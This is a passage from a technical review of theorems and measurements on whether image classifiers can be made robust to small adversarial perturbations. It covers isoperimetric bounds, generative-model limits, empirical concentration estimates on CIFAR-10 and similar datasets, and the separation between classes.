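| 1/10 | 10 | at least 13% | at least 94% | at least 99.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | at least 23% | at least 99.3% | at least 99.99% |

A classifier with no errors can be vulnerable almost everywhere. Vulnerability increases with the number of classes, because each class has a smaller region and more of that region is near its edge. The bound does not depend on the dimension d, so a perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most 1 is enough at any resolution. By comparison, two random points are about 23 apart in the cube of 32×32 colour images and about 158 apart in the cube of 224×224 colour images.

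An adversary can also choose which wrong label to produce. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every label's region fills at least a fraction v of the cube, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen region is at most about √(ln(1/v)/π). This is 0.86 when v is a tenth and 1.48 when v is a thousandth, which is small compared with typical distances in high dimensions.

### What peak density does to the bound

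A moderately large U makes little difference. With the simple formula, raising U from 1 to one million increases the ℓ2 budget for 99% vulnerability from about 0.95 to about 2.24. The bound fails only when U grows exponentially with d, which can easily happen. If the values of all images in a class lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the class fits into a cube of side 1/2, whose volume is 2⁻ᵈ, so U is at least 2ᵈ. For d = 3,072, the formula then gives no guarantee until ε exceeds 26, which is more than the distance between two random images.

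Lowering the contrast in this way does not make the classes more robust. If all the classes lie in the smaller cube, the theorem applies inside it, with the budgets in the table halved. A large U therefore makes the bound useless but does not show that a robust classifier exists. Shafahi and colleagues expect U to be large for real images, because neighbouring pixels have similar values.

They also prove a weaker statement that needs no limit on U. If a class occupies more than ½exp(−πε²) of the cube and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, at least one member of the class has an adversarial example within ε. At ε = 10, the budget in one of their illustrations, that threshold is about 2×10⁻¹³⁷. They prove this by expanding the class itself until it covers more than half of the cube, so it must overlap another label's region. But this guarantees only one vulnerable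 image, so robust accuracy could still be nearly 100%.

### Other ways to measure the change

The theorem gives the same bound for an ℓ∞ budget as for an ℓ2 budget of the same size. At ε = 8/255 and U = 1, the simple formula gives about −4, which guarantees nothing, and even the sharper form in the table gives low percentages. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a total ℓ2 change of 1.74, but the ℓ2 bound of close to 100% at that size doesn't carry over, because an ℓ2 adversary may need to put most of the change into a few coordinates, exceeding the ℓ∞ limit.

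The ℓ∞ bound is weak because some tasks on the cube are robust. Suppose the true label depends only on whether the first of the 3,072 values is above one half. A classifier that reads that value makes no errors, and an adversary who may change each value by 8/255 can alter its answer for only 6.3% of images. That figure matches the first row of the table, so no theorem that covers every classifier and every such class can guarantee more. For the dark and light images, changes of the same size can move the average by six standard deviations, enough to change nearly every label.

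For ℓ0 budgets, where an attacker may change up to ε input values, Shafahi and colleagues prove that at least a fraction 1 − 2U·exp(−ε²/d) of the class is vulnerable. With d = 3,072 and U = 2, 136 changed values (4.4%) are enough to make 99% of the class vulnerable. With U at one million, 243 are enough.

### Images from a smooth generator

Real images may lie on a thin surface inside the cube, in which case U is infinite and the cube theorem does not apply. Fawzi and colleagues use a generative model instead of a density on the cube. They assume that each image is g(z), where g is a smooth function and z is a latent vector drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution in k dimensions. In the simplest case, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

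Any classifier of images also divides the latent space into regions, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies there. Take the latent vectors of all images outside one class and expand that set by ε/L. Every vector in the expansion produces an image within ε of an image with a different label. Doing this for each class and adding up the results gives a bound on the share of images whose predicted label can change within ε. If no label covers more than half of the images, this share is at least

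$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2L^2}\Big).$$

At ε = 2L, this bound is 83%. To compare 2L with the size of an image, Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average ℓ2 length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √k. If L = 1 after scaling, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of the average image length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The number of pixels does not affect these percentages. The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, which does not involve true labels, so it also applies to classifiers that make no errors.

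More classes again mean less robustness. A perturbation of 0.67L is enough to change the label of at least half of the images when there are two equally common classes, 0.36L when there are ten, and 0.20L when there are a thousand. The limit falls towards zero as the number of classes, K, grows, but only logarithmically.

A classifier can match the two-class limit if its boundary is flat in the latent space and g stretches distances by exactly L. Irregular boundaries are much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard that divides the latent space into unit cubes with alternating labels. For k = 100 and L = 1, a perturbation of 0.05 changes the label of at least 99% of images on the checkerboard, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

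The perturbed images in this proof are all outputs of the generator, but a real adversary may also use images that the generator never produces. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier can limit this advantage by giving each input the label of the nearest image that the generator can produce. If the smallest successful perturbation among generated images had length r, the smallest among all images now has length at least r/2, by the triangle inequality.

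The same argument helps explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and neither gives any label to more than 45% of them. For any class, the set of images that neither classifier assigns to it then holds at least half of the probability, so one can expand this set as before. At ε = 2L, at least 73% of images each have a perturbation that changes both predictions, though the two new labels may differ.

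Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with the robustness of trained networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained a generator with k = 100 on each dataset. The table lists the size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of average length. "Generated only" restricts the adversary to images from the generator, and "latent" measures the change to z instead of the image.

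| Data and classifier | Ordinary error | Latent | Generated only | Any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, limit for every classifier | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SVHN, small network (LeNet) | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, limit for every classifier | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
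| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network about ten times as robust to arbitrary perturbations, but the theorem's limit is still 50 times higher. On SVHN, the limit is about 26 times the robustness of the best network. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the weakness of these networks.

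Part of the gap may come from a loose limit. The latent limit requires no estimate of smoothness, and the networks fall short of it by a factor of about 2.5 on SVHN and between 4 and 6 on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suspect that their smoothness assumption makes the image limits too high. But the image limits are also estimates, based on 100 latent vectors and a numerical search for the largest change in the image. If the search missed larger changes, the true limits are higher than the table shows.

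### Noise within a class

One generator for all classes must pass smoothly from one class to the next. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, instead makes an assumption about each class separately, so the classes may be far apart. The assumption is a transportation-cost inequality. Write μ for the distribution of the class and ν for any reweighted version of it. The class has noise level σ if, for every ν,

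$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Here W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn μ into ν, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how strongly ν reweights μ. The inequality holds for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. It also holds for the uniform distribution on a sphere, with a σ that depends on the sphere. Passing a distribution through a map with Lipschitz constant L multiplies its σ by at most L, so a class with its own smooth generator also satisfies the inequality.

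The inequality leads to a limit on robustness in a few steps. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier does not assign to the class, so μ(B) is its error rate on the class. Restricting μ to B is a reweighting with relative entropy ln(1/μ(B)), so moving the whole class into B takes a distance of at most ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/μ(B))). Let C be the set of inputs further than ε from B. By the same reasoning, moving the class into C takes at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ(C))). Since B and C are at least ε apart, these two distances must add up to at least ε. For any budget above ε₀, rearranging gives

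$$\mu(C)\ \le\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and μ(C) is an upper limit on the robust accuracy for any budget slightly larger than ε.

For an error rate of 1%, the critical budget ε₀ is about 3σ, and robust accuracy is at most about 15% for a budget of 5σ and 1% for 6σ. Even 6σ is small in high dimensions, since two random members of a Gaussian class with d = 3,072 are about 78σ apart.

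This theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors on the class, because ε₀ is then infinite. It also allows considerable robustness when classes are well separated. For two Gaussian classes whose centres are 10σ apart, the best classifier errs about three times in ten million, and ε₀ is about 5.5σ. That is slightly more than the 5σ distance from either centre to the midpoint, where any classifier must change its answer.

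Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version for every imperfect classifier, with a critical budget smaller by a factor of √d. This cannot be correct in general. Suppose a class is standard Gaussian with d = 3,072, and a classifier errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The stated critical budget is about 0.055, but moving the first coordinate by that much raises the error only to about 1.2%, and moving the other coordinates has no effect.

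Some tasks have such a limit because an accurate classifier must rely on many weak coordinates. Dohmatob recounts an example by Tsipras and colleagues in which the label is +1 or −1. The first coordinate matches the label 70% of the time, and every other coordinate is the label times a small number η, plus noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 3,072 and η = 0.055, averaging the weak coordinates gives about 99.9% accuracy. An adversary allowed ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2η, or 0.11, can shift all the weak coordinates so that their distribution is exactly that of the opposite class. Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy then has robust accuracy of at most 2.3%.

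### Counting all possible images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all images of a given size and bit depth, without assuming anything about how a data source produces images. If a classifier assigns at most half of these images to a class, changing 2 + c√n of an image's n pixels is enough to change the label of all but a fraction 2exp(−2c²) of the images in that class.

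To move at least 99% of the class, an adversary needs to change about 54 of the 1,024 pixels (5.3%) in a 32×32 image, or 367 of the 50,176 pixels (0.7%) in a 224×224 image. The perturbation is therefore small in the proportion of pixels changed, but each of those pixels may change from black to white. With 8 bits per colour value, the corresponding ℓ2 budgets are about 3.7 and 6.3. At higher bit depths, the ℓ2 bound approaches about 3.3 regardless of image size.

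The proof treats every possible image as a node in a network and links images that differ in one value. If a class had a large core of images robust to a certain number of changes, all images within that many steps of the core would also belong to the class. But sets in this network expand so fast that there would be more of these images than the class contains.

Dai and Gifford also show that no theorem covering all classifiers can improve on the square-root growth. Their example is a classifier that separates dark images from light ones by adding up the pixel values. The sum for a random image typically differs from the halfway value by an amount proportional to √d, so changing the label of most images takes on the order of √d changes.

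The theorem needs no data distribution because it counts every possible image equally. Counted this way, most of the images that the classifier labels "dog" are static, and photographs of dogs are a negligible fraction. A classifier could therefore be robust on every photograph without contradicting the theorem's claim about most images in the class.

### Do the true labels change as well?

The cube theorem holds for any rule that assigns labels to inputs, including the true labelling. So if a class is spread thinly over the cube, most of its members must be close to inputs with a different true label. In the opening example, every image that the adversary turns light really is light. The program fails only under the corrupted-instance definition, because the adversary has removed the information about the original label, which no classifier could recover.

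The cube inequality also limits the distance between classes, even if most of the cube is static with no true label and a nearby image might be meaningless instead of belonging to another class. If two classes each have a peak density of at most one million, each must occupy at least a millionth of the cube. Expanding one of them by about 4.1 then covers at least 99% of the other. Each covered image is therefore within about 4.1 of an image in the first class, and the point halfway between the two is within 2.1 of both. No classifier can give that point both labels, so the classes are too close together for the task to have a robust solution at a perturbation budget of 2.1.

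Dai and Gifford accept that their theorem applies to people. They imagine a person in a room who labels each image or leaves it unlabelled, while a computer repeats the earlier answer if an image comes up again. If the person leaves random static unlabelled, the labelled images make up less than half of all images, and changing a few pixels must be enough to make most of them meaningless. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, using the example of a thin parachute outline that covers few pixels but is recognizable on both a photograph and random static. Such outlines can still be large in ℓ2 distance, and Dai and Gifford leave open what their ℓ2 bound means for human vision.

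Fawzi and colleagues argue that either small perturbations can fool human vision too, or a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space cannot describe natural images. If human vision is robust, they conclude, models of natural images need a low latent dimension or abrupt changes, such as a separate generator for each class. The limits for their own generators do not require either conclusion, because with k = 100 they are still 10% and 36% of an image's length.

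For photographs at the perturbation sizes usually tested, the evidence favours the second option. Changing each pixel by a few brightness steps does not appear to change what a person sees, so human labelling seems to be an accurate and robust classifier on nearly all photographs. If so, no theorem that covers every classifier can imply widespread vulnerability on those photographs at those perturbation sizes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody can search for the worst perturbation for a person as they can for a network. Dai and Gifford also cite experiments in which perturbations made to fool networks influenced people's answers.

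Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the measure of distance. Their theorem shows that some tasks have no robust solution. If people can label the perturbed images reliably, a robust solution exists, so a network's failure on those images is a defect in the network that the theorem doesn't explain.

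## Do real images satisfy the assumptions of the impossibility theorems?

The impossibility theorems apply only to data that is spread out in certain ways. Some assume concentration of measure, and the cube theorem assumes classes whose peak density U is not exponentially large. Mathematicians have proved these properties for spheres, Gaussians and random pixels, but photographs resemble none of these. Since 2019, several groups have tried to measure how concentrated real images are and how much of the cube they occupy.

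### Estimating concentration from samples

Among all classifiers with an ordinary error of at least r, the lowest possible robust error under the error-region definition is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of an error set E can have:

$$h(r,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\mu(E)\ge r\}.$$

One minus this value is the intrinsic robustness for these classifiers, the highest robust accuracy that any of them can reach.

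An impossibility theorem has to show that h is large, but one example is enough to show that h is small. Suppose someone finds a set that contains 5% of images and whose expansion contains only 6%. A classifier that is wrong on exactly this set has a robust error of 6%, so no argument from concentration can prove that every classifier with 5% error has a higher robust error. This classifier exists as a function, although nobody can write it down without knowing the true labels. Failing to find such a set does not show that h is large, because one may still exist, so these searches can raise estimates of the maximum achievable robustness but cannot lower them.

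Researchers have only a sample of images and cannot try every possible set, so they search a family of simple shapes. The shapes must be simple because a complicated set can overfit the sample. For example, a set made of tiny balls around 5% of the sampled images contains 5% of the sample, and its expansion reaches no other sampled image because photographs are far apart. But the set would contain almost no new photographs. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the set on one part of the data and measuring it on the rest.

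*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general method of this kind with a proof of convergence. Each candidate error set is a union of T balls for ℓ2 budgets, or everything outside a union of T boxes for ℓ∞ budgets. The best set in the family gives an estimate that converges to the true h as T grows, if the sample contains at least T⁴ images. This guarantee holds only in the limit. The main CIFAR-10 test used 40 boxes, for which T⁴ is 2.56 million, but the dataset has 60,000 images. The search is also a heuristic that may miss the best boxes.

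The search ranks images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, keeps those with the smallest distances, groups them into T clusters and draws a box around each. The error set is everything outside the boxes, so it consists of unusual images. If it included part of a dense cluster, expanding it would quickly cover the whole cluster.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched an even simpler family: the half-spaces on either side of a flat cut, which grow most slowly for Gaussian data. Expanding one gives another half-space, which makes the calculation exact. If the half-space contains the points with w·x + b ≤ 0, a point x outside it is at an ℓ∞ distance of

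$$\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

A good cut therefore runs across a direction along which images vary a lot relative to the sum of the magnitudes of the direction's weights. Prescott and colleagues tried the data's principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and versions of these with each weight raised to some power. For each direction, they moved the cut until the required share of images lay beyond it.

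The first test used Gaussian data with d = 784, where theory gives the lowest possible robust error. For a 5% error rate and an ℓ∞ budget of one standard deviation, it is 25.95%. The half-space search found a set with a robust error of 26.4%, while the best set from the box method had 89.8%.

### From 18.1% to 6.3%

The table compares the two methods on image datasets. MNIST is the standard collection of 28×28 handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST has clothing images in the same format. Each entry gives the share of test images that fall in the set the search found, followed by the share that fall in its expansion. The required error rate was 1% for MNIST and 5% for the others.

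| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 8/255, the best known robust error for a classifier with at least 5% ordinary error fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. About 5.2 percentage points of that 6.3% are ordinary error, so the perturbations add only about one point.

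Trained networks do far worse than these estimates. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues, which had 12.7% ordinary error and 53% robust error. Even the box method found a set of 14.2% that grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, the equivalent network had 10.7% robust error and the box method's estimate was 8.3%, so they judged the network close to the limit. The half-space result of 1.75%, for nearly the same ordinary error, suggests that the network only seemed close because the box method's search was weak.

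The low ℓ∞ figures are weaker evidence about photographs than they appear, because random noise also has a low figure. If every pixel value is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, images whose first pixel value is below 0.05 make up 5% of all images, and expanding this set by an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 raises its share to only 8.1%.

The ℓ2 results are better evidence. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a union of balls that contained 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images, and expanding it by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49 raised that share to only 5.83%. If the images were uniform noise, any set of that initial size would grow to at least 34%, by the isoperimetric inequality for the cube. CIFAR-10 photographs are therefore much less concentrated than the uniform distribution on the cube. On MNIST, they found a set containing 1.08% of the images that grew to 2.12% when expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, whereas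 the most robust network they knew of had a robust error of 20% at that distance.

### Labels and generators

These searches ignore the labels, so they can return error sets that no sensible classifier would have. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian classes. The slowest-growing set is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. Any reasonable classifier labels those points correctly and makes its mistakes near the border between the classes, where an error set expands faster.

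Zhang and Evans therefore consider only error sets whose images are ambiguous to people. They use CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label and 2 if everyone chose the same alternative. If 70% chose the official label and 30% chose a single alternative, it is 0.6.

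More than 80% of the test images have a label uncertainty score below 0.1. The images misclassified by leading robust networks have an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required the error set to average at least 0.17. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ordinary error of at least 8%, this lowered their estimate of the highest possible robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best trained network at the time reached 66%, so label uncertainty would account for about a third of the 24-point gap between that network and the original estimate.

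But the 82% is not a firm limit, although Zhang and Evans describe it as the most one can hope for. It comes from a set they found by heuristic search, and a better set would raise it. They also switched from half-spaces to unions of hypercubes and had only 10,000 images, so part of the fall from 90% may come from a weaker search. The requirement of 0.17 is based on the mistakes of existing networks, and future classifiers may not make the same ones.

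They also tested whether letting a classifier abstain on ambiguous images would help. When one robust network abstained on the most uncertain 2% of images, its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the network had failed on all the images it abstained on, accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%.

Generative models offer another way to test this, because a theorem about a generator's images gives a true upper limit on robustness for those images. Fawzi and colleagues estimated a limit for CIFAR-10 far above what networks achieve, but their theorem assumed one smooth generator for all classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed this restriction in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020). Their generator takes the class label as an input, so the classes need not blend into one another. They proved limits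 for a general class of classifiers and applied them to two image benchmarks with perturbations bounded in ℓ2 norm. These limits were also much higher than the robustness of the best trained models. As Prescott and colleagues point out, such limits describe the generator's images, which may differ from real ones.

One approach can only underestimate the ceiling on robustness, and the other gives an upper limit only for images that imitate real ones. Despite these weaknesses, both put the ceiling well above the robustness of trained networks. Concentration of measure is therefore unlikely to be the main reason trained networks are vulnerable on these small-image benchmarks.

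### Enlarging an image without adding information

Concentration estimates exist mainly for small images, and higher resolution might make classifiers more vulnerable to small perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues studied an artificial case in which the effect of resolution is known exactly. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, so b = 2 turns a 28×28 image into a 56×56 image.

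They proved that enlarging the digits leaves the fundamental limit unchanged once the ℓ2 budget is multiplied by b. Suppose that for every classifier of the original digits, a random image from a given class has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least p. Then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, a random image from that class has one within bε with probability at least p. The converse also holds.

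The proof of the first direction turns any classifier of enlarged digits into a classifier of small ones by enlarging the input first. Each pixel's change in the small image appears b² times in the enlarged image, so the ℓ2 length of the whole change grows by a factor of b. An adversarial example within ε therefore becomes one within bε. For the converse, a classifier of small digits becomes a classifier of enlarged ones by averaging each b × b block first. Averaging reduces the ℓ2 length of a change by a factor of at least b, so an adversarial example within bε in the large image gives one within ε in the small image.

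Ordinary training did not preserve this equivalence. Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on images 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide, and without adversarial training, the networks for larger images were far easier to attack. Since the limit was equivalent at all three sizes, the difference must come from the training. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the network doubled each time the width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. They suspect that these networks were close to the limit, but the same doubling would occur if the networks fell short of it by the same factor at every size.

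Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56×56. The two problems have almost the same dimension (3,072 and 3,136) and ten classes each, yet CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They argue informally that this is partly because CIFAR-10 has a lower peak density U, since its images are more varied and their neighbouring pixels are less alike.

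### How much of the cube does a class occupy?

Estimating a density in thousands of dimensions is difficult. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), Krusinga, Shah and colleagues extracted density estimates for natural images from GANs, which are generators trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They concluded that these densities are hard to interpret and of limited use.

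Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured volume instead. They asked whether each class is localized, which here means that nearly all of it fits into a set of volume about exp(−λd) for some positive λ. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images from 10 image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

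They reduced the same high-resolution originals to several sizes, changing the dimension but not the subject matter. For each class, they then found the smallest box that was aligned with the principal components and contained every image. The value of λ is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, divided by d, so exp(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths.

| λ | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
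|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For the average VegSeed class, the typical side length shrinks from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. The volume would fall exponentially with d if λ stayed constant, and it falls faster than that because λ rises.

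This makes the cube theorem useless for such classes. A class that fits into a box of volume exp(−λd) has a peak density U of at least exp(λd). Because the theorem multiplies U by roughly exp(−πε²), its guarantee is positive only when πε² is about λd or more. The budget must therefore be at least about

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\pi}}\,\sqrt d .$$

With λ = 0.8 and d = 3,072, this is about 28, or half the cube's diameter. For VegSeed at 96×96, it is about 160, or 96% of the diameter. If λ exceeded π, the bound would give no guarantee at any budget.

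A small class can still be very vulnerable if the classifier gives it an equally small region. But the classifier has to divide the entire cube among its labels, so it could give each of the 15 VegSeed classes a fifteenth of the cube. A class that occupies a tiny part of its region can have a wide margin around it.

Whether it does depends on how far apart the classes are, which λ does not measure, since two classes can each occupy a tiny volume and still be next to each other. Much of the effect in the table is common to all classes. For ResynthDB at 32×32, λ is 1.28 for the average class and 1.17 for the whole dataset, so most of the shrinkage comes from features that all the images share.

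The values of λ also depend on a questionable procedure. A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than d images, and at 96×96, d is 27,648. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rotated, flipped, cropped, filtered and compressed each original to produce at least 30,000 per class. The 300 originals vary in at most 299 independent directions, so in nearly all of the other directions the width of the box reflects the alterations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this procedure a numerical device and do not claim that it reproduces the true distribution of the class.

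New images may also fall outside the box. Even if all 30,000 images were independent photographs and the axes were fixed in advance, a new image would lie beyond the previous extremes in about one of every 15,000 directions. At 96×96, that is nearly two directions per image. This probably has little effect on the conclusion, because lengthening every side by 10% would lower λ by only about 0.1. The artificial variety of the images is a more serious problem, since a class of real photographs might vary in ways that these alterations do not reproduce.

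### Attacks at four resolutions

The theorems do not settle what happens to these images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked trained networks directly. They used MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image model pre-trained on captioned pictures. They trained each of these four designs without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step and with adversarial training. They did this for three datasets at four resolutions, from 64×64 to 400×400, which gave 192 networks.

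For each correctly classified image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. They then recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images. The table gives this figure for the most robust network in each case. Multiplying it by the number of pixel values and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 length.

| Dataset | Measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
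|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change | 6.67×10⁻⁴ | 1.00×10⁻⁴ | 7.36×10⁻⁵ | 4.32×10⁻⁵ |
| VegSeed | Total ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change | 3.16×10⁻⁴ | 1.49×10⁻⁴ | 8.65×10⁻⁵ | 5.68×10⁻⁵ |
| Food-30 | Total ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change | 7.11×10⁻⁵ | 3.75×10⁻⁵ | 6.48×10⁻⁶ | 3.08×10⁻⁶ |
| ResynthDB | Total ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

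The mean squared change falls with each increase in resolution, and from the lowest resolution to the highest it falls by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB. On VegSeed, a typical change per pixel value drops from between six and seven brightness levels to less than two. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension rises. However, the total ℓ2 length of the perturbations grows with each increase in resolution on Food-30, and on VegSeed it is greater at 400×400 than at 64×64. Whether higher resolution makes a network less robust therefore depends on whether the adversary's budget is fixed per pixel or for the whole image.

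The two theorems of Shafahi and colleagues give two cases to compare with the measurements. If the extra pixels only repeated existing ones, as in the enlarged digits, the limit on the mean squared change would stay constant. If the classes were spread over the cube with a fixed U, the cube theorem's limit on the total length of the change would stay constant, so the limit on the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39 between 64×64 and 400×400. The measured factors of 15, 6 and 23 lie between these two cases.

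Targeted attacks, which aim for a wrong label chosen in advance, required larger changes to the image than untargeted ones. On VegSeed, they needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change at 64×64 and 2.3 times at 400×400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it rose from 3.5 to 3.9, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues warn that such small perturbations make the ratios sensitive to numerical error.

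Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and resolution, and its settings may have contributed to the fall in mean squared change. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If this means an ℓ2 length of 0.01 per step, as it usually does, no training perturbation was longer than 2, and a perturbation of a given length changes each pixel less when spread over more pixels. But the mean squared change also fell for networks without any defence. For an undefended ResNet-50, the total length rose from 0.41 to 0.91 on Food-30 and fell from 0.29 to 0.16 on ResynthDB, where the network has to rely on subtle traces left by the image generators.

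## Under what conditions does a robust classifier exist?

A robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Let X_k be the set of all inputs that belong to class k, and let D_k(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of X_k. Suppose that every two classes are more than 2ε apart. The nearest-class rule, which gives each input the label with the smallest D_k, then has a robust error of zero at budget ε:

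1. Take an input x from class k and let the adversary move it to x′, at most ε away. Since x itself is in X_k, D_k(x′) is at most ε.
2. For any other class j, D_j(x) is more than 2ε. A move of length ε can reduce this distance by at most ε, so D_j(x′) is still more than ε.
3. Class k is therefore still the nearest, and the rule labels x′ correctly.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 budgets. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the condition is also necessary. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels.

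The rule can come from a smooth function. For two classes, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use the score

$$h(x)=\frac{D_-(x)-D_+(x)}{2\varepsilon}$$

and answer with its sign. The score is above 1 on the positive class and below −1 on the negative class. A perturbation of length t changes each distance by at most t, so it changes the score by at most t/ε, and an adversary with budget ε cannot bring it to zero. For more classes, they compute D_k/ε for each class and choose the smallest. The same principle can certify neural networks. As *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) explains, a robustness guarantee is easy to compute for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

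None of this gives a practical method, because the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class. With only a sample, the nearest training image may not belong to the nearest class.

### How far apart are real classes?

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset beside twice the usual perturbation budget. For the last column, they assigned the labels at random.

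| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Two training images | Test and training image | Two training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance between classes is larger than 2ε once a few bad examples are removed. SVHN contained one image twice, labelled "1" and "5", and Restricted ImageNet had three photographs that were each labelled both "cat" and "dog". Yang and colleagues conclude that these tasks do not inherently force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They add that they measured only samples, and that classes might lie closer together in the full distribution.

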